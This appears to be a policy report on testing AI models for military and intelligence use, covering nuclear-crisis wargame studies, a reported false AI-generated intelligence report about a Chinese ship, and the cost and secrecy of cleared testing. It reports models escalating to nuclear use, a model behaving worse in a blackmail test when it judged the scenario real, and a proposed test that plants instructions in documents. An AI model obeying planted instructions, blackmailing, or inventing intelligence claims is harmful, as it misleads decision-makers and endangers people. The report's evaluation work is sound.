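Test results that show a capability are the most likely to hold for military versions. If an institute shows that a model can find and exploit flaws in software, the same model can presumably do so for a government. The National Security Agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos on an "experimental" basis for this kind of work, according to a reprint in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Results that do not show a capability are less likely to hold, because fine-tuning and better tools can add one.

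With behaviour, bad news is usually worth more than good news. Suppose, for illustration, that one shared model in five has a certain fault, such as obeying instructions that an enemy has planted in a document. If the shared model has the fault, the army's version also has it 60 per cent of the time, the figure in the earlier example about priorities. If the shared model lacks the fault, the army's changes introduce it 10 per cent of the time. Before anyone tests anything, the chance that the army's system has the fault is:

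**0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, or 20 per cent**

A perfectly reliable test of the shared model would raise the chance that the military version has the fault to 60 per cent if it found the fault, and lower it to 10 per cent if it did not. Suppose instead that heavy fine-tuning introduces the fault 30 per cent of the time. The starting chance becomes 36 per cent, and a clean result lowers it only to 30 per cent. Finding the fault still raises it to 60 per cent, which should be reason enough for an army to look for the fault in its own version.

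Testing the shared model can show what it is capable of and which faults a military customer should look for. If the military version is only lightly modified, the tests can also provide evidence that some of those faults are less likely. The tests can't show how often the deployed system misleads duty officers, what an agent does with the permissions it has in deployment, or whether military training has introduced a new fault. Answering those questions requires testing the deployed system, or a faithful copy, with its data and users.

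How much retesting an army needs depends on what it has changed. It can find out part of this with little effort by running the institute's unclassified questions on its own version and comparing the scores. Similar scores would give it some reason to rely on the civilian findings, but only for the behaviour those questions measure. A large difference would mean that the adaptation had altered the model, and that the army should repeat the civilian tests before relying on them.

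## How reliable is model judgement in military and intelligence tasks?

Researchers outside government have already written some of the unclassified questions that such a comparison would need. In most of them, a model plays or advises a national leader in a crisis, and the researchers record how far it escalates. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The practical worry is therefore that a model can influence a human's decision by drafting the options. Public tests of an intelligence analyst's daily work are much harder to find, although the near-boarding of the Chinese ship began with that kind of work.

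### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the crisis experiments. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn runs as follows:

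1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move and gives its confidence in the prediction.
3. It announces what it intends to do, then privately chooses an action, which may be different. Neither model sees the other's choice before making its own.
4. The program reveals both actions and moves territory towards the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap between them.
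5. The program deducts military losses from both sides.
6. A nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which raises it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was one.
7. A side that is five points ahead on territory wins. Otherwise play continues until the scenario's deadline or, if it has none, the fortieth turn.

The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They see only descriptions in words, while the program scores each action from −95 to 1,000. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850. The threat shifted the balance by about nine points, and GPT-5.2 won outright.

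Payne counts how often each model reached four thresholds on the ladder:

| Threshold | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 125 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 450 | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 850 | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

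Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so one case changes a model's figure by seven percentage points. The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 comes from two cases in which an accident turned a less severe choice into total war. Only Gemini chose total war deliberately, and it did so once. Accidents may also have raised some of the figures for the lower thresholds.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that concede something to the opponent. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

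The most useful result for an evaluator is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every such game against a rival model. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

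### From wargames to repeated questions

Payne's work follows two studies of models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results varied by model, and a model's aggressiveness depended on whether it first simulated a discussion among the players or stated their decision directly. It is therefore hard to conclude from this study that models in general are more warlike than experts. The simulated discussions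 also contained little real exchange.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested models on single decisions instead of games. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects that included escalation, intervention and alliances. The models differed widely, and their advice changed with the country they were advising.

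CSIS researchers and the AI company Scale AI followed this with the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues in August 2026. Half of its 151 scenarios are about escalation. The model reads about a crisis and recommends no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which real state was making the decision. In some versions, they also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, for a total of 380,560 responses. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can show what models tend to recommend but not whether the recommendations are good.

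In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of responses, and most of these were threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but only in 1.9 per cent of its responses. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of responses.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference is that a game contains many decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time in 20 independent decisions, the chance of it doing so at least once would be 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32 per cent. That is still well below Payne's figures, so the rivalry, the rules of the game or the particular models must explain the rest. Neither study's rates therefore show how often a model would recommend using nuclear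 weapons to a real headquarters.

The benchmark's findings on consistency are more troubling for anyone who has to approve such a system. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. This is well above chance, since random guessing among five options would produce five matching answers about once in 625 prompts. But an official who tried the model once on a crisis and liked its advice might well have received different advice on a second try. The reshuffled options and a setting that lets models vary their wording probably caused some of this inconsistency. An army could choose a stricter setting, but that would make bad advice more repeatable too.

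Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues accept that different advice for different states may be strategically appropriate, but their design can't show whether it is. When they compared the models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation, but none differed significantly on whether a state should build nuclear weapons. The Pentagon may therefore have changed some kinds of advice a great deal and others hardly at all when it changed the model inside its Maven targeting platform.

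### Drama, stakes and human baselines

One objection to Payne's experiment is that his prompts encourage dramatic behaviour. In one scenario, he tells a rising power that the opportunity "may not come again", and Claude repeated the phrase when explaining why it had to press its advantage. The briefing describes one of the two leaders as unpredictable and inclined to bravado, and Gemini then called its unpredictability a tool. The rules also reward escalation by giving territory to the side that goes further. A model that worked this out had good reason never to make a concession, so the finding that the models never did may reflect the game as much as the models.

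Payne replies that some history is desirable because it lets models draw on what they know about real crises. Each model also played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. He argues that the models would have behaved alike if the Cold War setting had dictated their behaviour, but they differed sharply. This is a good argument that the prompt doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show how far the models would have escalated with a less dramatic one. The CSIS benchmark offers some evidence that dramatic wording affects some models more than others, since the added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models.

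The stakes in these games are also simulated, and a model may recognise that. It would not necessarily be more careful if it thought the crisis was real. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it concluded that the situation was real. Payne concedes that his scenarios are deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks the games can show where a model's reasoning differs from a human's before armed forces rely on its advice. Jensen and colleagues also say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use. They defend it because it lets them change one factor at a time, and because military planners also give decision-makers a set of options to compare.

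The lack of a good human baseline is more serious. Payne's games had no human players, so he compares the models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. He acknowledges that this record covers only 80 years and may partly reflect luck. Jensen and colleagues used experts to write and check the scenarios, which doesn't show how those experts would have answered. Lamparth and colleagues had experts play, but those experts weren't under the pressure a president would face with missiles on the way. Without a baseline, nobody can say that a nuclear-option rate of 23 per cent is too high for these scenarios. Buyers can still compare models, and would want to know that one recommends nuclear options nearly three times as often as another on the same questions.

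Small changes in wording can also change the results. In work that Jensen and colleagues summarise, rewording a crisis or running it again altered the models' decisions, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats this sensitivity as encouraging. It added two simple interventions to the design of an earlier wargame, found that escalation fell substantially, and concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security were premature. This finding counts against the view that escalation is built into the models. But if a few instructions can reduce escalation, others could presumably increase it, including text planted by an enemy. A test run without the army's own instructions may therefore overstate or understate how much a model would escalate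 in use.

Results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and warned that 21 games were too few to give firm statistics for every finding. The best remedy for both problems is to repeat the tests. Payne has put his code online, and Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and responses, so an institute or an army can run the same questions on each new version. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs, random answer orders, a variety of countries and separate tests for each subject. Developers may end up training future models on published questions, so an evaluator would also need to keep some private.

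### The Chinese ship

A model advising on a crisis is usually given the facts, but an intelligence analyst has to establish them. Models already show a good deal of strategic knowledge. Small Wars Journal reported in April 2026 that the US Army War College had tested four AI systems on its capstone exam and all had passed. Passing the exam doesn't show how often a system will misread a cargo list when the sources are incomplete and someone wants an answer quickly.

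The near-boarding of the Chinese ship involved just such a failure, which CNN reported on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The claims in the story don't all have the same support. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* and Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine* both relay how many of CNN's unnamed sources stand behind the main ones:

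| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US forces prepared to intercept the ship because of the report | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| AI tools had invented things elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One source |
| AI puts analysts under pressure to report faster | Several sources |
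| What the ship was carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |

Officials have not confirmed this account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the original intelligence about the ship's manifest, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The many later accounts mostly repeat CNN's, so they don't corroborate it. The story is plausible and detailed, but it relies on people whom outsiders can't question. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one person's judgement of what might have happened if the boarding had gone ahead.

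If the account is right, a chatbot reached a false conclusion, an analyst accepted it, and AI was used again to write it up as a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* relays that military officials trust such reports. Later readers would have seen the usual format and had little reason to suspect how the conclusion had been reached. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of events.

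A test of the shared model (level 2) could have measured the first of these stages. An evaluator might write a few hundred invented cargo lists, add conflicting reports, and count how often the model names a dangerous cargo that the documents don't support. The command could have used the results to choose a model that makes this error less often, or to decide against this use. The test could not have caught this particular mistake, and a good score might have led the analyst to trust the model too much.

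Ships carrying parts for nuclear weapons are extremely rare, so most of the alarms from even an accurate tool can be false. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries such parts, and that a tool correctly flags 99 per cent of those ships and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag about one real case and ten false ones. It would classify about 99.9 per cent of all ships correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The more surprising a finding is, the more it needs to be checked against the original evidence, even if the model's average score is high.

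A test of the deployed system (level 3) could have examined more of the chain. With the real interface and data, testers could check whether the tool shows which source supports each statement, whether it flags conflicts between sources, and whether a finished report still shows that AI wrote it. They could also plant a false lead and see whether analysts notice. But such a test covers only systems submitted for testing. If the analyst was using a commercial chatbot without approval, there may have been no deployed system to test. The chatbot's use of secret intercepted communications suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was an approved tool on a government network. Even an approved tool could have run a commercial model.

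The most direct safeguard would have been a rule that a second person must trace every important claim to its source before a report goes out. Officials found the error by doing much the same thing, but only after the operation had begun. Such a rule works whichever chatbot the analyst used, and nobody has to predict the error in advance. CNN's sources described no common standard for this kind of check. According to BOL News, different parts of the government use different tools, rules and safety standards, and no single framework exists for independently verifying what the tools produce.

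Rules that require people to check AI output depend on the checkers' attention, which AI may weaken. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study in the same article found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users made them more confident but "no closer to the truth". Neither study measured the performance of trained intelligence staff, who may be more suspicious than most people. But some of CNN's sources said that younger analysts in particular were inclined to trust the tools. A command that introduces a checking rule should therefore test it by sending a few false reports through the system in an exercise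 and counting how many the checkers stop.

In the ship case, the checking rule would have been the most likely to catch the error, followed by a test of the deployed system and then a civilian test of the shared model. The civilian test would mainly have helped the command decide beforehand whether analysts should use the model for this task and how strict the checks should be.

### Could AI reduce misidentification?

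Supporters of military AI argue that people make these errors too, and that better identification could save civilians. The strongest recent example is the American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026, which killed more than 150 people. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Reed Albergotti that humans were responsible, not AI, which critics had quickly blamed (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings said that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that didn't show the school. Lawmakers had asked whether a person verified the target and were still waiting for an official explanation when that article appeared.

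Software ought to be good at preventing this kind of error. A program could compare a thousand targets with recent satellite images, maps and lists of schools, and alert an officer to any mismatch. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades, according to The Decoder, and said that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. He also thought that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The shortage he describes is a reason to automate checks, but it also means that fewer people are available to catch the software's mistakes.

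There is some evidence that AI can find things analysts miss. In 2019 an American operation called Sable Spear used AI to study the trade in Chinese fentanyl from unclassified data. It found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious activity than human analysts working alone, according to The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024). Fortune (2024) adds that AI-written summaries of the evidence saved the agencies countless hours. But a longer list of suspects is better only if the additional names are right, and the reported figures don't include how many of the listed companies and people were innocent. Wrongly listing someone as a suspect also does less immediate harm than wrongly listing them as a target, if investigators check the list before acting.

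A fair test would give the same past cases to analysts working alone, to the AI alone and to analysts using the AI. It would count the protected sites each group mistook for targets and the real targets each group missed. Public wargames don't test this, because they give the model the facts and measure what it recommends. The analysts would also need to work under realistic time pressure, because an analyst who catches every error in an unhurried trial may catch few during a campaign.

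Even a good result would not show that fewer civilians will die. Suppose that a staff without AI misidentifies 4 in every 1,000 targets and strikes 300, making 1.2 mistakes on average. If AI halves the error rate but lets the same staff strike 1,000 targets, the average rises to two, so the campaign endangers more civilians even though each strike is safer. However, faster strikes might sometimes shorten the war. To settle the question, someone would need to know how many targets the forces struck, how many they misidentified and what they would have done without the AI, and most of the relevant records are secret.

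## What could a civilian evaluator do, given secrecy and limited staff?

An outsider would need the state's permission to study those records or test the systems behind them. In the United States, an evaluator faces five barriers: personal security clearance, the need to know, approved rooms and networks, limits on foreign nationals, and review before publication. Britain has similar barriers, but the figures below are American.

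### Five barriers to a classified test

People can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company with its own clearance, sponsors them for particular work. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. For the tier that includes Top Secret, the whole process took an average of 220 days in the summer of 2025 and 148 days in early 2026, against a target of 75, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, left the slowest tenth of cases out of those averages. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports official figures for contractors that include every case and are considerably higher.

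| | Top Secret tier | Secret tier |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, January to March 2026, fastest 90% of cases | 148 days | 85 days |
| Contractors only, latest figures, all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April to June 2026 | 24 days | 11 days |

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the first row is the better guide for them. METR's staff would probably count as contractors.

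The last row is less encouraging than it looks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start before the final decision, but a contractor's employee needs a temporary clearance to read classified material in that period. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that nobody publishes how long it takes to get one. Jones also describes a rule that a contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A private evaluator therefore can't have a team cleared in advance in case an agency calls.

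These figures warrant some care because GAO found that 86 per cent of the government timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate. Its sample was small, 42 figures from one quarter of 2024, and the agencies say they have since corrected their method. GAO also found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened from 2022 to 2025, before the recent improvement.

An evaluator with a security clearance still needs a reason to see each set of secrets, and a separate official decides who may join the most sensitive programmes. These rules suit an engineer who maintains one radar much better than an evaluator, because evaluators learn what is normal by comparing many models. An evaluator who may see only one targeting tool cannot tell whether its error rate is unusual.

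Even then, the evaluator can't do the work in an ordinary office, because the most sensitive intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. These rooms have intrusion alarms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. They have no standard official price. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the local cost of an ordinary office and adjusts it for each security feature. Trade estimates are only rough. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, while Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) says that small or complex rooms often cost more than $1,000 per square foot. A government official still has to inspect and accredit the finished room.

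An evaluator could avoid the cost of building a SCIF by borrowing an agency's. The agency would then control both the system and entry to the facility. It would also have to approve the evaluator's software before anyone loaded it onto a classified network, and frontier evaluators use a lot of software, much of which they change every few weeks.

Only citizens can generally hold a US security clearance. A non-citizen can occasionally get access to specific information, but not the temporary clearance that lets a citizen start early. Agencies also close some documents to all foreigners, including allies. AI researchers come from all over the world, so an institute's best expert on scheming may be unable to join the team. Colleagues could describe the model's behavior to that expert in general terms, but subtle deception is hard to diagnose without the transcript.

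The last barrier is official review of what the evaluator writes after the test. People who accept access to secrets usually agree to submit their later writing on the subject for this review. The reviewers may work for the agency whose system the evaluator tested. They should remove only what is secret, but a serious fault in a military system is likely to be both secret and embarrassing, and readers can't tell which was the reason for removing a passage.

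### How harmless facts can add up to a secret

An evaluator can partly avoid the five barriers by using only public material, but American classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not.

MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. An organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans. Someone asks which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days, and the system works out an answer that appears in none of the documents. Lee sells security products and was describing a danger of using AI, but a person with a spreadsheet could draw the same conclusion, and so could an enemy who reads test reports.

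An evaluation's choice of questions can reveal secrets, as can the answers. Suppose an institute working with an air force publishes 400 questions about ventilation shafts, concrete and power supply, all drawn from engineering textbooks. An enemy could infer that the air force is planning to attack underground sites. A high score would suggest a capability. A note that the model does badly when a site has several entrances would reveal a weakness, and the enemy could respond by building sites with several entrances.

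The risk that a public test reveals secrets depends on who wrote it. An uncleared evaluator who invents a border crisis from newspaper reports can hit on a real secret only by luck, and an enemy would have no reason to think they had. If the same evaluator writes the test after a month inside a headquarters, each question becomes a possible clue to what they saw there. An evaluator who gets a clearance can therefore lose some of the freedom to publish that made them useful. An institute could limit this loss by having people without access write its public tests.

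### Secrecy that officials could avoid

Pentagon leaders do not claim that every secrecy restriction is necessary. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told them in a memo that outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information were endangering the department's mission. According to ExecutiveGov, he wrote that the resulting dysfunction "leads to incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems".

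An incorrect classification can be too low as well as too high, so the memo alone doesn't prove that the department keeps too much secret. An Air Force notice from August specifically reports frequent overclassification. It attributes this and high error rates to the outdated programs of the hundreds of officials who have the authority to originally classify information. It also reports a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Neither document gives the share of secrets that are unnecessary, and AI test results may not be typical of other secrets.

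Feinberg's remedy is a set of AI-assisted tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment. He ordered a limited version within 180 days, or by early April 2027. He was concerned that bad classifications make data hard to share and slow the department's own work, so the tools may help officials who can't read each other's files more than they help outsiders. If the tools learn from past decisions, they could also repeat old mistakes faster.

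Still, the memo could help an institute negotiate a test, because an agency can hardly insist that its classifications are beyond question when its own deputy secretary has written otherwise. The institute could ask officials to classify each finding separately and to name the harm that publishing it would do. Officials might then keep secret that the model misreads a particular enemy's call signs, but release the finding that it becomes less accurate when two reports conflict.

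### What a classified result loses

A cleared team might discover, on a secret network, that a model tends to drop the word "possibly" when it summarises a report. If the whole result stays secret, the military user may still benefit, which could be reason enough to do the test, but much of the test's other value is lost.

Nobody outside can repeat the test, so a mistake in its method may go uncorrected. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that some results and methods need scrutiny from more than one institute because evaluation is a young field. Other institutes also can't add the "possibly" test to their own collections, and may spend months discovering the same fault. Legislators without access can't ask why an agency kept using the model.

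The developer may be unable to correct the fault, because most of its engineers may lack the clearances to see the failed examples they would need. The commercial version could then keep dropping "possibly" from hospital notes and insurance reports, even though the government knew about the problem. This harm is the easiest to avoid, because a tester who understands the fault can usually write ten harmless examples that produce it and send those to the developer.

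Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a compromise for audits of AI companies, in which the auditor gives the full report to directors, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishes a shortened or redacted one. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The public can learn from a shortened report that an audit took place and roughly what the auditor concluded, but others can't use it to replicate the audit, and readers have to trust whoever shortened it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A redacted report that takes six months to clear may therefore describe a model that the army has already replaced.

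Publication can be risky even for civilian work. Thurnherr points out that methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model can help people who want to misuse it, and that leaked results can show them which research directions are promising. Thurnherr recommends that institutes share standards and testing software freely, decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results, and withhold most results on unreleased models. By that reasoning, an institute should publish its test for dropped words but be much more careful with a test of how well a model plans sabotage.

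### An unclassified test of intelligence summaries

An evaluator without access to secrets could assess summarising with an unclassified proxy test, which imitates the work using public material. Summarising suits this kind of test because it is common work, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship began with something like it, and most of the skill lies in handling conflicting sources, and an evaluator can invent such sources. The design below is one possibility, and its numbers are illustrative.

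Former analysts write 300 packets about fictional countries in the style of old declassified reports. Each packet holds about 20 short documents, such as translated messages, port records, drone logs and news stories. They also prepare an answer sheet that lists the facts the documents support, the points on which they conflict, and one tempting but unsupported conclusion. In a packet about a freighter, for example, two documents might mention "special cylinders", while a third, easy to overlook, identifies them as fire extinguishers. Some packets contain an instruction planted by an enemy, such as a line telling any AI reader to describe the cargo as safe.

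The model writes a one-page summary of each packet five times and names a source for every claim. Graders then count several kinds of error separately:

- claims that no document supports, with those that could change a decision counted as critical
- important facts that the summary leaves out
- conflicts between sources that it fails to mention
- statements that it presents as more certain than the documents allow
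- planted instructions that it obeys

A single grade would not distinguish a dull summary from a dangerous one. A group of analysts should work through some of the same packets under the same deadline to provide a human baseline.

The result would be precise enough to compare models, but not to approve one. If a model makes a critical error in 6 of 300 packets, the measured rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate on packets of this kind could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 4.3 per cent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the model from one that fails on 10 per cent of packets. The earlier limit of one dangerous error in 1,000 would require about 3,000 error-free cases, far more than the 300 tested here.

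The test would reveal much of what an army wants to know about the shared model. It could show which models invent claims and whether a new version is worse than the last. It would reveal almost nothing about the real interface, the analysts who use it or an enemy's actual methods of deception. Invented documents also tend to be tidier than real ones, and a model may detect the difference. The evaluator should keep perhaps a third of the packets private so that developers can't train on them.

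An agency could measure how closely a public test built from imitation reports matches one built from real reports, without releasing any secret material. It would build a second version of the test from real reports, run five commercial models on both versions, and publish only whether the models ranked in the same order on each. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a perfect match would be unlikely if the tests had nothing in common. A poor match would be a reason not to rely on the public version.

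Writing the packets would not be expensive. If each takes an analyst a day, and an analyst costs $300,000 a year for 220 working days, a set of 300 packets costs about $410,000 and can be reused for many models. Grading would take a person 500 hours per model, at 20 minutes for each of 1,500 summaries (five for each of the 300 packets). An evaluator would probably have another model grade the summaries first, then have people check the critical errors and a random sample of the rest.

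### What a cleared team would cost

The American institute, CAISI, is poorly placed to take on either kind of test. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it counts a temporary loan that brings CAISI to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

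CAISI has problems besides money. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress began to ask why.

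Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington. CAISI's halt to publication matters more here, because an unclassified test loses much of its advantage over a classified one if the evaluator can't publish the result. For now, the British institute or a private body such as METR would be better placed to run the summarising test.

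No public budget exists for a cleared frontier evaluation team, so the following is only an estimate. The price per square foot comes from the trade sources above, and everything else is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four evaluators, a former intelligence analyst and a security officer, at $300,000 each with overheads | $1.8 million |
| Secure room | 1,500 square feet at $1,000 per square foot, spread over five years | $0.3 million |
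| Classified computers and network | A guess that depends on what the agency lends | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | | **$3.0 million** |

That would take 30 per cent of CAISI's regular budget, or 20 per cent with the loan. The same sum would be less than 4 per cent of the British institute's budget. Borrowing a room would cut the cost by only a tenth, but it would save a year or more of building and inspection.

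The greater loss may be the other work evaluators would have done. If four people can test a new commercial model in four weeks, spending a 48-week working year on classified systems would displace 12 such tests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed a little more than 40 evaluations in total. A private evaluator with 40 employees would be committing 15 per cent of its staff. If those employees had to wait 243 days for Top Secret clearances, the average for contractors, they could do no classified testing for about eight months, though they could write public tests in the meantime.

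All this lowers the priority of a classified test under the earlier rule, because the test would take more resources and the five barriers make it less likely to change anything. The case is stronger for the British institute, which has more money and connections. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, so it presumably has some people who know how to work with secrets.

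### Could military work bring money and staff?

Supporters of military testing can reasonably reply that these budgets are not fixed, since governments fund defence more readily than standards offices. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps funding. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The more immediate funding proposals are modest. One bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million but has little chance in this Congress.

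If the Pentagon paid the whole $3 million, a classified team would no longer take money from commercial testing. The team could help commercial testing if the Pentagon let the institute use its tools elsewhere, since a tool built to catch invented claims in intelligence reports would catch them in medical ones. Some researchers may also prefer to work on problems where a mistake could kill someone.

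A shortage of staff is harder to fix than a shortage of money. ClearanceJobs describes an industry that already competes aggressively for cleared workers, and few of those workers can have much experience testing frontier models. Until an institute had hired and trained new evaluators, it would have to reassign some of its current ones to military and intelligence applications, and its commercial testing would suffer while the new team waited for clearances.

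Brundage and colleagues suggest another source of demand by recommending that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with particularly strong requirements for fields such as health and defence. An evaluator could do much of that work on the shared model without entering a SCIF. But somebody would have to pay for the audits, and the paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that researchers find ways to make auditors less dependent on the organisations they audit.

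That worry applies to a defence ministry as much as to a company. If the Pentagon added $3 million to this year's $15 million, CAISI would get a sixth of its income from the department whose systems it was testing. The Pentagon could end the payments after a result it disliked, and if the result was classified, few outsiders would know why.

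## How have civilian bodies overseen secret state programmes?

Civilians with security clearances have checked secret state work for decades, in nuclear weapons plants as well as intelligence agencies. They depend on the organisation they examine for access, as a cleared AI evaluator would. The statutes, letters and agreements governing the nuclear bodies aren't about AI, so they apply to AI evaluation only by analogy. One American privacy board, however, had begun to ask about AI before it lost most of its members.

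| Body | What it can do | Access to secrets | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | Investigate and recommend, but not give orders | By law, whatever the board considers necessary | Recommendations, letters, site reports and a list of refused requests |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | License sites, order improvements and prosecute | Inspectors on site, within the limits of defence exemptions | Legal notices and inspection summaries |
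| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (UK) | Regulate defence nuclear work that the law exempts from civilian control | That of an insider, as part of the ministry | Its rules, but no longer its annual reports |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Approve or refuse warrants and inspect how agencies use them | By law, any document or system that a commissioner asks for | An annual report, from which the prime minister can remove secrets |
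| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Review counterterrorism programmes and advise | Classified records, except those on covert action | Unclassified versions of its reports |

### America's nuclear safety board

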